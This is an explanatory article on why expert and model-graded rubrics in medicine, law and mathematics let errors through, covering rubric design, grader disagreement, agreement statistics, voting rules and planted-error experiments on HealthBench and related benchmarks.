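# Which model errors survive expert grading rubrics in medicine, law and mathematics

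## How a rubric turns an answer into a grade, and where errors get through

Large language models now write legal opinions, mathematical proofs and long answers to medical questions. Such work is harder to mark than a multiple-choice test because no answer key can list every acceptable text. Doctors, lawyers and mathematicians therefore either grade it themselves or write a rubric, a list of what a good answer should contain, and have a second language model check answers against it. Rubrics have become the leading way to assess open-ended answers in medicine and, since 2025, in law. Developers also use rubric scores as a reward when they train new models.

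A dangerous mistake can leave an answer's score unchanged. *When Rubrics Fail* (Farrow, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes two medical answers, one with a safe instruction and the other with a dose a hundred times too large. A model grader, meaning a language model that applies a rubric in place of a person, gave them indistinguishable scores. To see how this can happen, suppose the rubric has ten criteria. Some award points for naming the likely condition, listing the warning signs and telling the patient when to see a doctor. Others take points away for errors such as discouraging a follow-up visit. If none of them covers the dose, both answers get the same result on every criterion, and the overdose doesn't lower the score.

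### Criteria, points and the score

According to *Health-SCORE* (2026), a paper on medical rubrics, a rubric consists of criteria, a description of what counts as passing each one, and a scheme for turning the results into a score. In *SoK*, a survey of ways to grade written legal answers, Nagl (2026) calls a rubric analytic if it breaks the expected answer into separate criteria, each with its own points or levels. Nagl calls it instance-specific if it is written for one task, such as a single exam question, rather than for a whole type of task.

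Each criterion usually carries a weight in points, and in the simplest design the grader marks it as met or not met. A presence criterion gives credit when the answer contains something, for example 5 points for advice to seek care the same day. An absence criterion takes credit away when the answer contains something wrong or unwanted, for example 8 points for a dose above the safe maximum. In HealthBench, OpenAI's medical benchmark with rubrics by physicians, the weights run from −10 to 10. The general score is:

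score = (points from all criteria that the grader marks as met, deductions included) ÷ (all positive points available)

If eight of the ten criteria above are presence criteria worth 5 points each and the other two are absence criteria worth −8 each, the positive points total 40. The safe answer and the answer with the overdose both earn all 40 and trigger neither deduction, so both score 100 per cent. If one of the absence criteria had been reserved for excessive doses, the answer with the overdose would have lost 8 points and scored 32 out of 40, or 80 per cent, still comfortably above a pass mark of 60. A plain sum of points cannot represent the judgment that one mistake ruins the whole answer. Nagl notes that, for this reason, writers on German law exams want each grading sheet to define such fatal errors in advance, with minus points or a grade below the computed one.

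Presence criteria also let errors through, because they cover only what an answer must include. Anything else in the answer goes unpenalised unless an absence criterion happens to match it. Sharma (2026), in *RubricRobustness*, took answers that model graders had already scored and damaged them by reversing statements, removing parts or adding irrelevant text. The graders reliably caught the reversed statements but often failed to penalise the irrelevant text, probably because adding text leaves every required item in place, whereas reversing a statement removes something a criterion requires.

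### Four routes by which an error survives

An error survives grading when it leaves the final grade unchanged or still passing. The hundredfold dose survived because no criterion in the rubric covered it. To measure how common such gaps are, Farrow and colleagues planted known errors, one at a time, in answers to 500 HealthBench questions. Three language models then judged, by majority vote, whether any of the criteria specific to the question concerned the altered content. For 66 per cent of the planted errors, none did. The figure was 72 per cent for wrong doses and 95 per cent for fabricated evidence, but only 24 per cent for advice to wait when the patient needed prompt care. This makes sense because a physician writing a rubric for a question about chest pain can foresee that urgency will matter, but cannot list every number or invented study that an answer might contain. Longer rubrics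 did not solve the problem. They produced fewer ties between the original and damaged answers, but some of the ties they broke went in favour of the damaged answer.

In other cases a criterion does cover the error, but the grader misses it. The clearest evidence comes from an experiment by Farrow and colleagues, who turned their list of error types into a rubric so that every planted error had a criterion describing its type. OpenAI's GPT-4.1 applied the rubric and marked the right criterion for 90.6 per cent of the fabricated evidence, 30.8 per cent of the wrong doses and 2.2 per cent of the omissions of information the reader needed. The criteria described errors in general terms and did not state, for example, the correct dose for the patient, so the grader had to supply the medical facts itself. A criterion as broad as "the answer is medically accurate" has the same weakness, even though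 it nominally covers every factual error.

Sometimes the grader sees an error, but the grading rules require them to discount it. German examination law, which Nagl describes in detail, has a developed rule of this kind for follow-on errors, which are steps that go wrong only because of an earlier mistake. The examiner may not penalise the same mistake twice. For example, a candidate who wrongly finds that no contract exists will go on to reject the claim for payment. The examiner deducts points for the first finding and judges what follows against the candidate's own starting point, with some discretion over how much the follow-on error counts. This is fair to a student, because the exam is meant to test reasoning. But a client who relied on the same text would get the wrong advice about the payment, and the grade would reflect only part of that failure.

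Errors can also get through when graders disagree and their scores are combined. Suppose three graders give an answer 90, 90 and 30 points out of 100, the last because she noticed an overdose. The mean is 70, so the answer passes, and it would also pass by majority vote. Farrow and colleagues saw a milder form of this when three model graders scored 2,039 pairs of answers, each an original and a copy with one planted error. GPT-4.1 scored the original higher in 30.8 per cent of pairs, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro in 39.8 per cent and GLM 5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai, in 40.9 per cent. A majority favoured the original in 33.8 per cent, less often than either of the two better graders alone. However, a majority favoured the damaged copy in only 6.2 per cent of pairs, less often than any single grader.

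When graders settle a disagreement by vote, the minority's objection is lost, and model graders may also fail to raise it. In a Thai bar-exam study that Nagl reports, three examiners disagreed about how to interpret a grading regulation that didn't address the point in question. Of 26 model graders, 22 gave scores that matched or came close to the majority's reading, and none reproduced the minority's. The minority's reading was defensible, but nobody had shown the majority's to be wrong, so the case is evidence of lost objections more than of surviving errors.

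### Who failed: the author, the expert or the model

Different people are responsible for errors that get through by these different routes. The rubric's author is responsible for a missing criterion, since even a grader who applied that rubric perfectly would pass the overdose. If the criterion is there but the mark is wrong, the fault is in the grading, whether by an expert or a model. One person may both set the standard and grade the answers, as a German law examiner does, whereas in HealthBench physicians wrote the criteria and a model applies them. Researchers also use rubrics written by language models, so the author may not be an expert. The people who run the exam or benchmark usually set the rules for discounting errors and combining marks.

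Human and model graders make mistakes for different reasons. According to the research that Nagl collects, human graders give higher marks to longer answers and legible handwriting, and their grades move towards any grade they have already seen. A model grader can go wrong because its knowledge stops at a certain date. When Farrow and colleagues replaced fabricated studies in 30 answers with real ones from after 2024, GPT-4.1 still classed 29 of the 30 as fabricated. These were false alarms rather than errors that survived grading, but they show that the high detection rate for fabricated studies came partly from flagging any study the model didn't recognise.

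One way to tell a bad rubric from a bad grader is to change the grader and keep the rubric. When three model graders were compared, the most common result for each was a tie between the original and the damaged copy. That consistency supports Farrow and colleagues' conclusion that the rubric's coverage is the main limit, although the graders differed a good deal on individual pairs.

Nagl describes a Polish study of the exam for the public procurement appeals board, in which a model grader had the examining committee's criteria and the correct legal analysis. The grader gave three model-written judgments 85 to 90 points out of 100, but the committee had failed all three for fundamental errors, with 8 to 37 points. The grader may have overlooked the errors, or the criteria may not have specified that such errors required a failing grade. The study did not test whether the grader would have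 caught them with an explicit rule.

### What agreement between graders measures

Researchers often defend a grading process by reporting inter-rater agreement, which is how often or how closely graders' marks for the same answer match. The simplest measure is percentage agreement, the share of answers marked by both graders that received the same mark from each. However, two graders who pass nearly everything will agree most of the time by chance.

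Cohen's kappa corrects for this. It compares the observed agreement with the expected agreement, which *Beyond kappa* defines as the probability of a match if the two graders' marks were unrelated. The formula is:

kappa = (observed agreement − expected agreement) ÷ (1 − expected agreement)

A kappa of 1 means perfect agreement, 0 means no more agreement than expected by chance, and a negative value means less than that. Suppose two graders read the same 100 answers and each flag 5 as containing a serious error, but they flag only one answer in common.

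| | Grader B flags | Grader B passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grader A flags | 1 | 4 | 5 |
| Grader A passes | 4 | 91 | 95 |
| Total | 5 | 95 | 100 |

They agree on 1 + 91 = 92 answers, so the observed agreement is 0.92. They would both flag an answer by chance with probability 0.05 × 0.05 = 0.0025 and both pass it by chance with probability 0.95 × 0.95 = 0.9025, so the expected agreement is 0.905. Kappa is therefore (0.92 − 0.905) ÷ (1 − 0.905), or about 0.16.

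Nearly all of the 92 per cent agreement comes from answers that neither grader flagged. If all nine flagged answers contain a serious error, each grader found five of them, and a rule that counts an error only when both graders flag it would count one. A third grader who flagged nothing would detect no errors but would agree with grader A on 95 answers, more than grader B does. Kappa for grader A and this third grader would be 0. When errors are rare, as one hopes they are in a good model's answers, graders can agree on most answers and still miss many of the errors.

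A low kappa does not prove that graders were careless. When one outcome dominates, the agreement expected by chance is already high, so a few disagreements can lower kappa sharply. *Challenges and Misinterpretations of Cohen's Kappa in Agreement Studies in Ophthalmology* gives the example of two examiners who agreed on 53 of 60 eyes, or 88 per cent. With 52 joint "yes" ratings and one joint "no", kappa was 0.18. With the same 53 agreements split 27 and 26, it was 0.77. Farrow and colleagues met this problem when they asked clinicians whether planted errors could change a patient's diagnosis or management. For the nine error types that gave a plainly wrong fact or instruction, pairs of reviewers agreed 84 per cent of the time. Yet Fleiss' kappa, a related measure for changing sets of graders, was only 0.29, because 87 per cent of the ratings were "yes". Percentage agreement and kappa are best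 read together, alongside the number of answers each grader flagged.

The usual statistic for grades on a scale is the intraclass correlation, which is roughly the share of the variation in grades that comes from differences between the answers rather than from differences between graders or random noise. In a 1968 study that Nagl cites, 17 American law professors graded the same essays without a scoring guide. The intraclass correlation was 0.58 for a single professor and 0.96 for the mean of all 17. A standard formula gives the reliability of the mean of k graders, each with reliability r, as kr ÷ (1 + (k − 1)r). Here that is 17 × 0.58 ÷ (1 + 16 × 0.58), or about 0.96. Averaging helps because individual quirks cancel out, but the calculation also counts one professor's correct objection as a quirk if the other 16 overlooked the flaw.

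The intraclass correlation can measure consistency, which ignores a constant gap between graders, or absolute agreement, which counts it. Liljequist, Elfving and Roaldsen (2019) point out in *Intraclass correlation* that a higher value for consistency than for absolute agreement indicates systematic bias, as when one grader always marks three points lower than the other.

Even perfect agreement between graders doesn't show that their grades are accurate. Nagl observes that a judge's grades can correlate perfectly with the human ones and all be three points too high, which doesn't affect a ranking but can decide whether an answer passes. Graders who use the same rubric can also miss the same errors. If ten careful physicians grade with the ten criteria that omit the dose, and award points only as the criteria direct, they will all give the answer with the overdose full marks. Researchers plant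 errors so that they know independently where the errors are and can test whether graders catch them.

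## Physicians who disagreed about the same medical answers

Physicians often disagree about whether a language model's answer is good enough. The largest public record of such disagreement is HealthBench, which OpenAI released in May 2025. To check its model grader, OpenAI had physicians mark thousands of answers, and in 22.5 per cent of cases they did not all give the same mark. Someone then has to combine the differing marks into a single grade, which can discard a correct objection.

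### How physicians built HealthBench and tested its grader

HealthBench has 5,000 conversations about health, each ending with a message for a model to answer. According to *Medmarks* (2026), a collection of medical benchmarks that includes HealthBench, a language model pipeline generated most of the conversations from lists that physicians had drawn up. The conversations were filtered for relevance, realism and consistency, and then 262 physicians from 60 countries wrote the rubrics. *ClinConsensus* (Zheng, Li and colleagues, 2026) reports 48,562 criteria in total, with a median of 11 per conversation. About 39 per cent of the criteria concern completeness and 33 per cent accuracy, according to Inspect Evals' *HealthBench*, a version of the benchmark for the UK government's evaluation software. GPT-4.1 grades each answer against the criteria one at a time.

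OpenAI tested this grader on a much smaller set of 34 consensus criteria. These cover behaviour that physicians considered critical, such as sending a patient to emergency care, and several physicians validated each one. Physician graders saw a conversation, an answer and one consensus criterion, and marked the criterion met or not met. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (Borgohain and Mariathas, 2026) reports 60,896 such marks by 186 physicians across 29,511 cases, where a case is one criterion applied to one answer. In 94.1 per cent of cases, exactly two physicians marked the criterion, and 77 per cent of all marks were "met".

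The agreement figures therefore apply to only 34 of the roughly 48,000 criteria. They also can't show the gaps in coverage that Farrow and colleagues tested for with planted errors.

OpenAI reported agreement of 55 to 75 per cent both between physicians and between physicians and the model, as Borgohain and Mariathas relate. This probably refers to macro F1, a measure that gives "met" and "not met" equal importance, because physicians were unanimous in 77.5 per cent of cases. For each of the two marks, one calculates:

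F1 = 2 × (cases in which both graders give the mark) ÷ (times the first grader gives it + times the second gives it)

Macro F1, the mean of the F1 scores for the two classes, was 0.709 for GPT-4.1 against the physicians. For physicians against one another, it ranged from 0.57 to 0.73, depending on the theme of the conversation.

Physicians agreed much more on "met" than on "not met", which the average does not show. If every case had exactly two graders, the overall rates would mean that both marked "met" in about 66 per cent of cases and both marked "not met" in about 12 per cent. F1 would then be 0.85 for "met" and 0.51 for "not met", so when one physician judged that an answer failed a criterion, a second would agree only about half the time. Kappa would be about 0.36.

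A model grader can agree with physicians on most cases and still overlook most failures. In *MAM-AI*, Ren (2026) compared five model graders with physicians' marks on 6,853 HealthBench cases to choose one for testing a midwives' assistant in Zanzibar. Where the physicians agreed, a grader that always answered "met" would have matched them 85.2 per cent of the time. Llama-4 Maverick had the highest agreement of the five, 88.7 per cent, but identified only 44.6 per cent of the failures that physicians had marked. GPT-5 identified 81.9 per cent of the failures but had the lowest overall agreement, 71.8 per cent, because it also failed many answers that physicians had passed.

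Physicians' differences also affected the rubrics. In *JHealthBench-L*, Hisada, Orimo and colleagues (2026) adapted 79 of the conversations to Japanese health care, with a language model drafting the changes and physicians correcting them. Over a third of the problems they fixed came from the original rubrics, not from translation or differences in Japanese care. One rubric deducted 8 points for desirable first-aid instructions. Another both awarded 7 points and deducted 10 for stopping a medication, apparently because several physicians had written criteria that nobody reconciled. A grader who follows such a rubric faithfully will penalise correct advice or reward answers that omit it.

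Two physicians who had not prepared the Japanese version of a given case then graded the same answer against it. They agreed on 75.6 per cent of 911 criteria, with a kappa of 0.51. Their total scores for an answer differed by an average of 0.235 out of 1. With a gap of that size, a borderline answer can pass or fail depending on who grades it.

### What explains the splits

Borgohain and Mariathas tried to find out where the variation in HealthBench's physician marks comes from. They coded "met" as 1 and "not met" as 0, and modelled each mark as a sum:

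mark = overall average + physician's leniency + criterion's easiness + remainder

The physician's identity explained 2.4 per cent of the variance in marks, and the criterion's identity explained 15.8 per cent. The remaining 81.8 per cent was specific to the individual case.

The 81.8% remainder includes both disagreement between physicians and ordinary differences between answers, as when both physicians pass one answer and both fail another. The overall rates allow a rough estimate of each. With two physicians grading each case, the variance within cases is half the rate at which they disagree, or about 0.11, out of a total variance of 0.18. So about 60 of the 81.8 percentage points come from physicians disagreeing about the same case, and the other 22 or so come from differences between answers on which they agreed.

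In a second analysis, Borgohain and Mariathas modelled whether the physicians split on a case. Which criterion was being graded explained only 3.6 to 6.9 per cent of the variance in these splits, depending on the measure. Some criteria are much harder to satisfy than others, but physicians do not split on them much more often. Rewriting the few worst criteria would therefore leave most of the disagreement in place.

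Removing the harshest or most lenient physicians would not help much either. Borgohain and Mariathas identified seven outliers, and leaving out their marks lowered the disagreement rate by 0.06 percentage points. But the 2.4 per cent measures only average leniency. A physician who always fails vague emergency advice and always forgives a missing drug interaction could come out as average, and so could a colleague with the opposite habits. The two would often disagree, and the statistical model would attribute their disagreements to the individual cases. Physicians who graded within their own specialty didn't disagree less, though this was a weak test because the researchers had to infer each physician's specialty from the cases the physician graded.

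The researchers also could not reliably predict which cases would split the physicians. A model that used features such as the length of the answer and the wording of the criterion reached an AUC of 0.58. AUC is the probability that a model ranks a random disputed case above a random undisputed one, so 0.5 is no better than chance. Models that used numerical representations of the full text performed no better than chance. Benchmark designers therefore have no easy way, at least with these features, to choose which cases should go to a third physician.

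The quality of the answer was more informative about when physicians disagreed. Borgohain and Mariathas conclude that physicians agree on clearly good and clearly bad answers and split on those in between. They measured quality by the share of "met" marks. Physicians split on only 1.9 per cent of cases where this share was above 0.94, but on 38.5 per cent where it was below a half. These figures show agreement only on good answers, and the claim about clearly bad ones rests on the shape of a fitted curve. Part of that shape is arithmetic, because two opposite marks average to exactly one half, so disagreement itself pulls the measure toward the middle. When the researchers left each case out of its own quality measure, the effect remained but explained about 3 per cent of the variation. If the pattern is real, errors may be harder to catch, because an answer that is sound apart from one flaw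 plausibly falls in the middle range, where physicians disagree.

The most useful result concerns uncertainty in the question. In a separate exercise, physicians had labelled some of the conversations by whether they contained uncertainty that more information could remove, such as missing context or ambiguous wording, or only real medical uncertainty. Borgohain and Mariathas compared the rates of disagreement in 8,526 cases:

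| Uncertainty in the conversation | Cases with a split | Odds of a split compared with no uncertainty |
|---|---|---|
| None | 13.2% | – |
| Only real medical uncertainty | 13.4% | 1.01 (95% interval 0.82 to 1.25) |
| Some that more information could remove | 28.0% | 2.55 (95% interval 2.13 to 3.06) |

Odds are the chance that physicians disagree divided by the chance that they agree, so multiplying the odds by 2.55 here roughly doubles the rate of disagreement. Physicians disagreed most when the patient had left something out, rather than when medicine has no settled answer. For instance, if someone asks whether to double their dose of a tablet without naming the drug, one physician may accept a general warning while another insists that the model should have asked which drug it was.

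This suggests, but doesn't establish, that clearer questions would reduce disagreement. Nobody added the missing facts to the same conversation to test this, and incomplete conversations may differ from complete ones in other ways, including the criteria that apply to them. The labels also explain only 3.4 per cent of the variation. The interval for real medical uncertainty rules out a large effect on the odds but not a modest one.

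Some of the unexplained remainder may be chance. No physician graded the same case twice, so the data can't distinguish a lasting disagreement from a judgment that the same physician would have reversed a week later. Borgohain and Mariathas cite a study of pathologists who re-read breast biopsies with atypia, a borderline finding, and repeated their own diagnosis only 53 per cent of the time. If physicians grading model answers are similarly inconsistent, more graders per case would help more than better criteria. The decomposition also doesn't show who was right when physicians disagreed, because a physician who failed an answer may have caught an error or misread a correct sentence.

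### Two groups of Chinese physicians on the same answers

ClinConsensus allows a comparison between whole groups of physicians. Zheng and colleagues, who work at Alibaba, assembled 2,500 Chinese medical cases, and physicians wrote 30 equally weighted criteria for each. Two separate groups of physicians then marked 11 models' answers to 250 of the cases. The first group had 90 physicians, 80 of them residents still in training. The second had 45, nearly all fully trained attending physicians. The two groups produced 82,500 pairs of marks on identical criteria.

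Macro F1 between the two groups averaged 0.772, ranging from 0.706 for answers by Kimi K2.5 to 0.837 for answers by DeepSeek V3.2. The groups marked 51.0 and 54.3 per cent of criteria as met, and macro F1 is close to simple percentage agreement when "met" and "not met" are about equally common. The groups therefore probably agreed on about 77 per cent of criteria, much like the physicians in HealthBench and the Japanese study. Physicians doing this kind of grading normally seem to disagree on roughly one criterion in four.

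The disagreements were concentrated in certain answers. For Kimi K2.5 and Claude Opus 4.6, over 28 per cent of answers had a macro F1 below 0.6, compared with 5 to 7 per cent for the three models with the highest agreement. In one case, a patient with long-standing diabetes reported worsening dizziness, chest tightness on exertion and near-fainting, with a blood pressure of 160/98. Claude Opus 4.6 recognised the hypertension and the cardiovascular warning signs, but its answer had a macro F1 of 0.253, which means the groups gave the same mark on at most about a third of the criteria. Grok 4.1 Fast's answer to the same patient had a macro F1 of 0.921.

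The groups disagreed about whether general advice satisfied criteria that called for specifics, such as stating when to seek emergency care, warning the patient not to adjust drugs alone and asking about current medication. An omission can therefore survive expert grading even when a criterion covers it. One plausible reason is that a physician who reads "watch for worsening symptoms" can fill in from experience when to seek emergency care, which a patient with chest tightness cannot do, and then marks the criterion as met.

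However, an unmet criterion often isn't an error. When Zheng and colleagues had physicians answer 285 of the cases, other physicians found that these answers met only 34 per cent of the criteria on average. Many of the 30 criteria must describe desirable extras that a competent physician leaves out. The rate of splits therefore can't be used to estimate how many dangerous mistakes get through.

As a grader, GPT-5.1 marked only 36.9 per cent of the criteria as met, far fewer than either group of physicians. It may have applied the criteria too strictly, or it may have detected omissions that both groups excused. The physicians' marks were the only standard, so every such omission counted against GPT-5.1. A smaller model that Zheng and colleagues trained on physicians' marks reached a macro F1 of 0.844 with the first group and 0.808 with the second, higher than the groups' mean agreement with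 each other. A grader trained this way learns the physicians' leniency as well as their knowledge.

### How a majority vote loses an error

To see what voting does to a real error, suppose that each of three physicians notices it with probability 0.3, and that whether one notices it has no bearing on whether the others do. The figure of 0.3 is only an illustration. Then:

probability that at least one notices = 1 − 0.7³ = 0.657

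probability that at least two notice = 3 × 0.3² × 0.7 + 0.3³ = 0.216

If three physicians each have a 30 per cent chance of noticing an error, independently of one another, at least one notices it about 66 per cent of the time, but a majority does so only about 22 per cent of the time. With five physicians, those figures are 83 and 16 per cent. A majority vote improves on a single grader only if each physician notices the error more often than not. If each has a 70 per cent chance, for example, a majority of three would catch it 78 per cent of the time.

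Both figures assume that the three physicians notice errors independently. If all three noticed or missed each error together, both figures would be 30 per cent. Physicians share much of their training and, in these studies, the same rubric, so the true gap is probably narrower than 66 against 22 per cent.

The case for voting is that it removes false alarms. Suppose that 50 of 1,000 answers contain an error and that each physician, again independently, also wrongly objects to 10 per cent of the sound answers.

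| Rule for recording an error | Real errors recorded, of 50 | Sound answers wrongly flagged, of 950 |
|---|---|---|
| One physician grades alone | 15 | 95 |
| At least one of three objects | 33 | 257 |
| At least two of three object | 11 | 27 |

Under the majority rule, 29 per cent of the flagged answers contain an error, compared with 11 per cent when a single objection is enough to flag an answer. The majority rule is therefore reasonable for ranking models, where many false alarms would obscure the real differences between them. It is a poor way to decide whether an answer is safe to give to a patient, because it misses 39 of the 50 errors.

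Two physicians usually grade each HealthBench case, so there is no majority when they disagree, and researchers sometimes discard these cases. Rao and Callison-Burch (2026), in *Decision Models vs. LLMs as Rubric Judges*, sampled 406 HealthBench cases from a pool that excluded ties. The physicians agreed 98.1 per cent of the time, but 356 of the cases had only two graders, so excluding ties guaranteed their agreement. On the 50 cases with three or more physicians, agreement was 87.3 per cent.

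Dropping ties can hide even more errors than voting does. If two physicians each notice an error independently with probability 0.3, both miss it 49 per cent of the time, only one catches it 42 per cent of the time, and both catch it 9 per cent of the time. Once the ties are dropped, both physicians have marked 84 per cent of the remaining errors as correct, so a model grader would lose points for flagging them.

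Some researchers bring in another physician instead. For *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models* (2026), three senior physicians in China marked a model's answers to 159 items. The researchers assessed each physician against the mark that the other two shared, and a fourth physician decided where those two differed. An objection therefore stands if one of the other two also raised it and the fourth agrees. But if both missed the error, the third physician's correct objection counts as a mistake. If each physician independently had a 0.3 chance of noticing an error, that would happen to 49 per cent of correct objections.

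Hisada and colleagues went further and had a group that included physicians review every disagreement over a mark. In the example with 1,000 answers, reviewing every disagreement among three physicians would cover 32 of the 50 errors, and all three would already have caught about one more. The reviewers would have to re-read about 288 answers, and nearly nine in ten of those would contain no error.

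## Known medical errors planted in graded answers

Planting known errors in answers lets researchers count how many go undetected. A vote or a review can settle the mark when physicians disagree, but neither can count the errors that every physician missed. Farrow and colleagues, at the University of Oxford, compared the score of each original answer with that of a copy containing planted errors. A rubric that works as a safety check should give the copy a lower score, but on HealthBench this happened in only 31.1 per cent of pairs.

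### Thirteen types of error

The researchers took their error types from published reports of mistakes that language models make in medicine and revised the list with help from a panel of clinicians.

| Error type | What goes wrong | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Under-triage | Advises waiting when the patient needs care | Telling someone with chest pain to see whether it passes in a few hours |
| Over-triage | Sends the patient to urgent care needlessly | Emergency services for a tension headache after a bad night's sleep |
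| Treatment error | Recommends something that contradicts the evidence | Removing part of the colon for acute diverticulitis |
| Missed contraindication | Recommends a drug that is unsafe for this patient | The acne drug isotretinoin during pregnancy |
| Dosage error | Right drug, wrong amount or timing | 2,000 mg of paracetamol for a mild headache |
| Threshold error | Right action, wrong cut-off or target | A blood pressure target of 135/85 instead of 130/80 |
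| Wrong diagnosis | Names the wrong condition | Diabetes as the likely cause of stomach pain |
| Additional diagnosis | Adds a condition without support | Pneumonia "and possible underlying COPD", a chronic lung disease |
| Omission | Leaves out a necessary step or safeguard | No warning against stopping the antidepressant sertraline abruptly |
| Failure to seek information | Doesn't ask for facts or tests it needs | Declaring that there is enough information to decide |
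| Fabricated evidence | Cites an invented study, statistic or guideline | A made-up "recent medical study" in favour of a treatment |
| Overconfidence | States a possibility as a certainty | "The condition is definitely cancer" |
| Overgeneralisation | Extends a finding to people it doesn't cover | A result for severe, treatment-resistant depression applied to all depression |

### Changing one thing in an answer

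OpenAI's o3 wrote the original answers to 500 HealthBench questions. Not every error type fits every answer. A dosage error, for example, needs a drug. Two other models therefore independently judged which types were possible for each answer, and a type was used only if both agreed. Google's Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite then edited the answers to add the errors without seeing the rubric, so it could not target gaps between the criteria.

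One worked example in its instructions concerns a woman with a blood clot in her calf after a knee replacement. The original answer recommends the blood thinner apixaban for three months. The edit shortens this to three weeks, which would stop treatment while the risk of another clot is highest. The answer also tells the doctor to review her at three months, so the editing model has to change that too, or the contradiction would reveal the error.

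A program then compared the two versions and rejected edits that exceeded the limits for their type. A dosage error could remove at most six tokens (words or pieces of words) and add at most six. A fabricated study could add two sentences but had to leave the existing text almost intact. Another model, GPT-5.6 Luna, then checked whether the copy contained exactly one error of the intended type, whether the error could change the patient's diagnosis or management, and whether the text still read naturally. The editing model retried each failed edit once, and the researchers discarded those that failed again. This left 1,921 pairs from 458 of the questions.

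The requirement that an error matter was fairly strict. In one example from the instructions, the judge should reject a change in a blood pressure target from 130/80 to 135/85, because the patient's urgent problem is a high potassium level and the change wouldn't affect his treatment. However, the researchers' table of error types uses the same change as an example of a threshold error.

### Would the errors matter to a patient?

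Twelve clinical reviewers (five doctors, four medical students, two physiotherapists and a pharmacist) checked a sample of the edits. The sample had 117 pairs, nine for each error type, and came from three editing models. Two reviewers looked at each pair, with the changed passage highlighted, and answered one question: "Could it change the diagnosis or management of the patient?"

The reviewers answered yes in 80.3 per cent of the 234 reviews, and the two reviewers agreed on 69.2 per cent of the pairs. Most of the disagreement came from fabricated evidence, overconfidence, additional diagnoses and over-triage. Across these four types, they agreed on only 36.1 per cent of pairs. In one case, an edit had attached an invented registry of 15,000 patients to a correct statistic about hair transplants. Both reviewers knew that the citation was false and disagreed only about what the patient would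 do with it. The physiotherapist answered no because the answer already explained the risks and benefits, while the doctor answered yes because a patient might consent to treatment on the strength of evidence that doesn't exist.

The reviewers didn't have to find the errors and didn't use a rubric. Their judgments support the claim that most of the planted errors were serious, but can't show how often a clinician would notice them in an ordinary answer.

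### Ties on all three benchmarks

Farrow and colleagues summarise the scores with a measure called paired AUROC:

paired AUROC = share of pairs in which the original scores higher + ½ × share of ties

Suppose there are ten pairs. The original scores higher in three, the damaged copy scores higher in one, and six are ties. Paired AUROC is then 0.3 + ½ × 0.6 = 0.6. A value of 1 means the original always scores higher, and 0.5 is what a coin toss would give. A rubric with six wins for the original, four for the damaged copy and no ties would also reach 0.6, because the measure equals 0.5 plus half the difference between the shares of wins and losses. It therefore needs to be read alongside the share of ties.

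The researchers repeated the experiment on two other benchmarks. HealthBench Professional, also from OpenAI, has 525 tasks that clinicians might give a model, such as working through a treatment decision, writing a note or finding evidence. Physicians wrote its rubrics, and GPT-5.4 applies them.

*LiveMedBench* (Yan, Ji and colleagues, 2026) takes its cases from online forums where verified physicians answer questions. A small language model, Qwen3-4B, turns each physician's reply into a rubric, which GPT-4.1 then applies. Two physicians checked 292 of the rubric criteria and found 96 and 91 per cent of them accurate and relevant. This is reassuring about the existing criteria, but because the physicians judged each criterion on its own, the check provides little evidence about errors that no criterion covers.

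| Benchmark | Pairs | Original higher | Tie | Damaged copy higher | Paired AUROC (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HealthBench | 1,921 | 31.1% | 57.7% | 11.2% | 0.599 (0.571 to 0.628) |
| LiveMedBench | 2,700 | 16.1% | 76.6% | 7.3% | 0.544 (0.523 to 0.565) |
| HealthBench Professional | 1,723 | 7.0% | 89.2% | 3.7% | 0.516 (0.501 to 0.531) |

Ties, in which the error made no difference to the score, were the most common outcome on every benchmark. They accounted for nearly nine in ten errors on HealthBench Professional, which is meant for clinicians' own work.

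Some answers scored higher with an added error, partly because the model grader marks the two versions separately and is not perfectly consistent. When the researchers had GPT-4.1 grade the same HealthBench pairs again on another day, 13.1 per cent changed outcome, for example from a tie to a win. If such slips help each version equally often, some of the original's wins must also be due to chance. Subtracting the original's losses from its wins roughly corrects for this, and suggests that the error itself lowered the score in about 20 per cent of the HealthBench pairs.

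These percentages don't estimate how many real errors the benchmarks miss. Fabricated evidence and threshold errors, two of the hardest types to detect, make up over a third of the HealthBench pairs because many answers had room for them, not because models make them that often. The editing model also had to blend each planted error into the text, while a model's natural mistakes may be clumsier or come several at a time. Nobody checked that the original answers were free of errors, but this matters less for the comparison because any mistake outside the edited passage appears in both versions.

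### Which errors lowered the score

The averages hide large differences between error types. The second column of the table below shows how many of 18 clinical reviews judged that an error of that type could change diagnosis or management. The next three columns show the HealthBench results.

| Error type (HealthBench pairs) | Judged serious, of 18 | Original higher | Tie | Damaged copy higher | AUROC, HealthBench | AUROC, LiveMedBench | AUROC, Professional |
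|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Under-triage (55) | 18 | 72.8% | 23.6% | 3.7% | 0.846 | 0.680 | 0.531 |
| Treatment error (233) | 17 | 60.5% | 34.0% | 5.6% | 0.774 | 0.665 | 0.547 |
| Missed contraindication (44) | 17 | 56.7% | 38.7% | 4.6% | 0.761 | 0.580 | 0.604 |
| Over-triage (103) | 13 | 46.6% | 41.8% | 11.6% | 0.675 | 0.577 | 0.512 |
| Omission (226) | 17 | 33.6% | 55.8% | 10.6% | 0.615 | 0.551 | 0.535 |
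| Wrong diagnosis (118) | 14 | 31.3% | 56.0% | 12.7% | 0.593 | 0.591 | 0.534 |
| Overgeneralisation (211) | 12 | 20.3% | 69.7% | 9.9% | 0.552 | 0.506 | 0.511 |
| Dosage error (146) | 18 | 19.9% | 68.5% | 11.6% | 0.541 | 0.512 | 0.500 |
| Overconfidence (73) | 12 | 17.8% | 72.6% | 9.6% | 0.541 | 0.497 | 0.490 |
| Additional diagnosis (42) | 13 | 19.0% | 66.8% | 14.2% | 0.524 | 0.497 | 0.500 |
| Threshold error (228) | 18 | 15.8% | 71.9% | 12.3% | 0.518 | 0.517 | 0.512 |
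| Fabricated evidence (436) | 9 | 18.8% | 65.6% | 15.6% | 0.516 | 0.501 | 0.506 |
| Failure to seek information (6) | 10 | 0.0% | 67.0% | 33.0% | 0.335 | 0.555 | 0.607 |

On HealthBench, the original answer scored higher than the one with the planted error in more than half of pairs for only three error types: under-triage, treatment errors and missed contraindications. On the other two benchmarks, this was not true of any error type. The results for failure to seek information are very weak evidence because they rest on only six pairs on HealthBench and 14 on HealthBench Professional.

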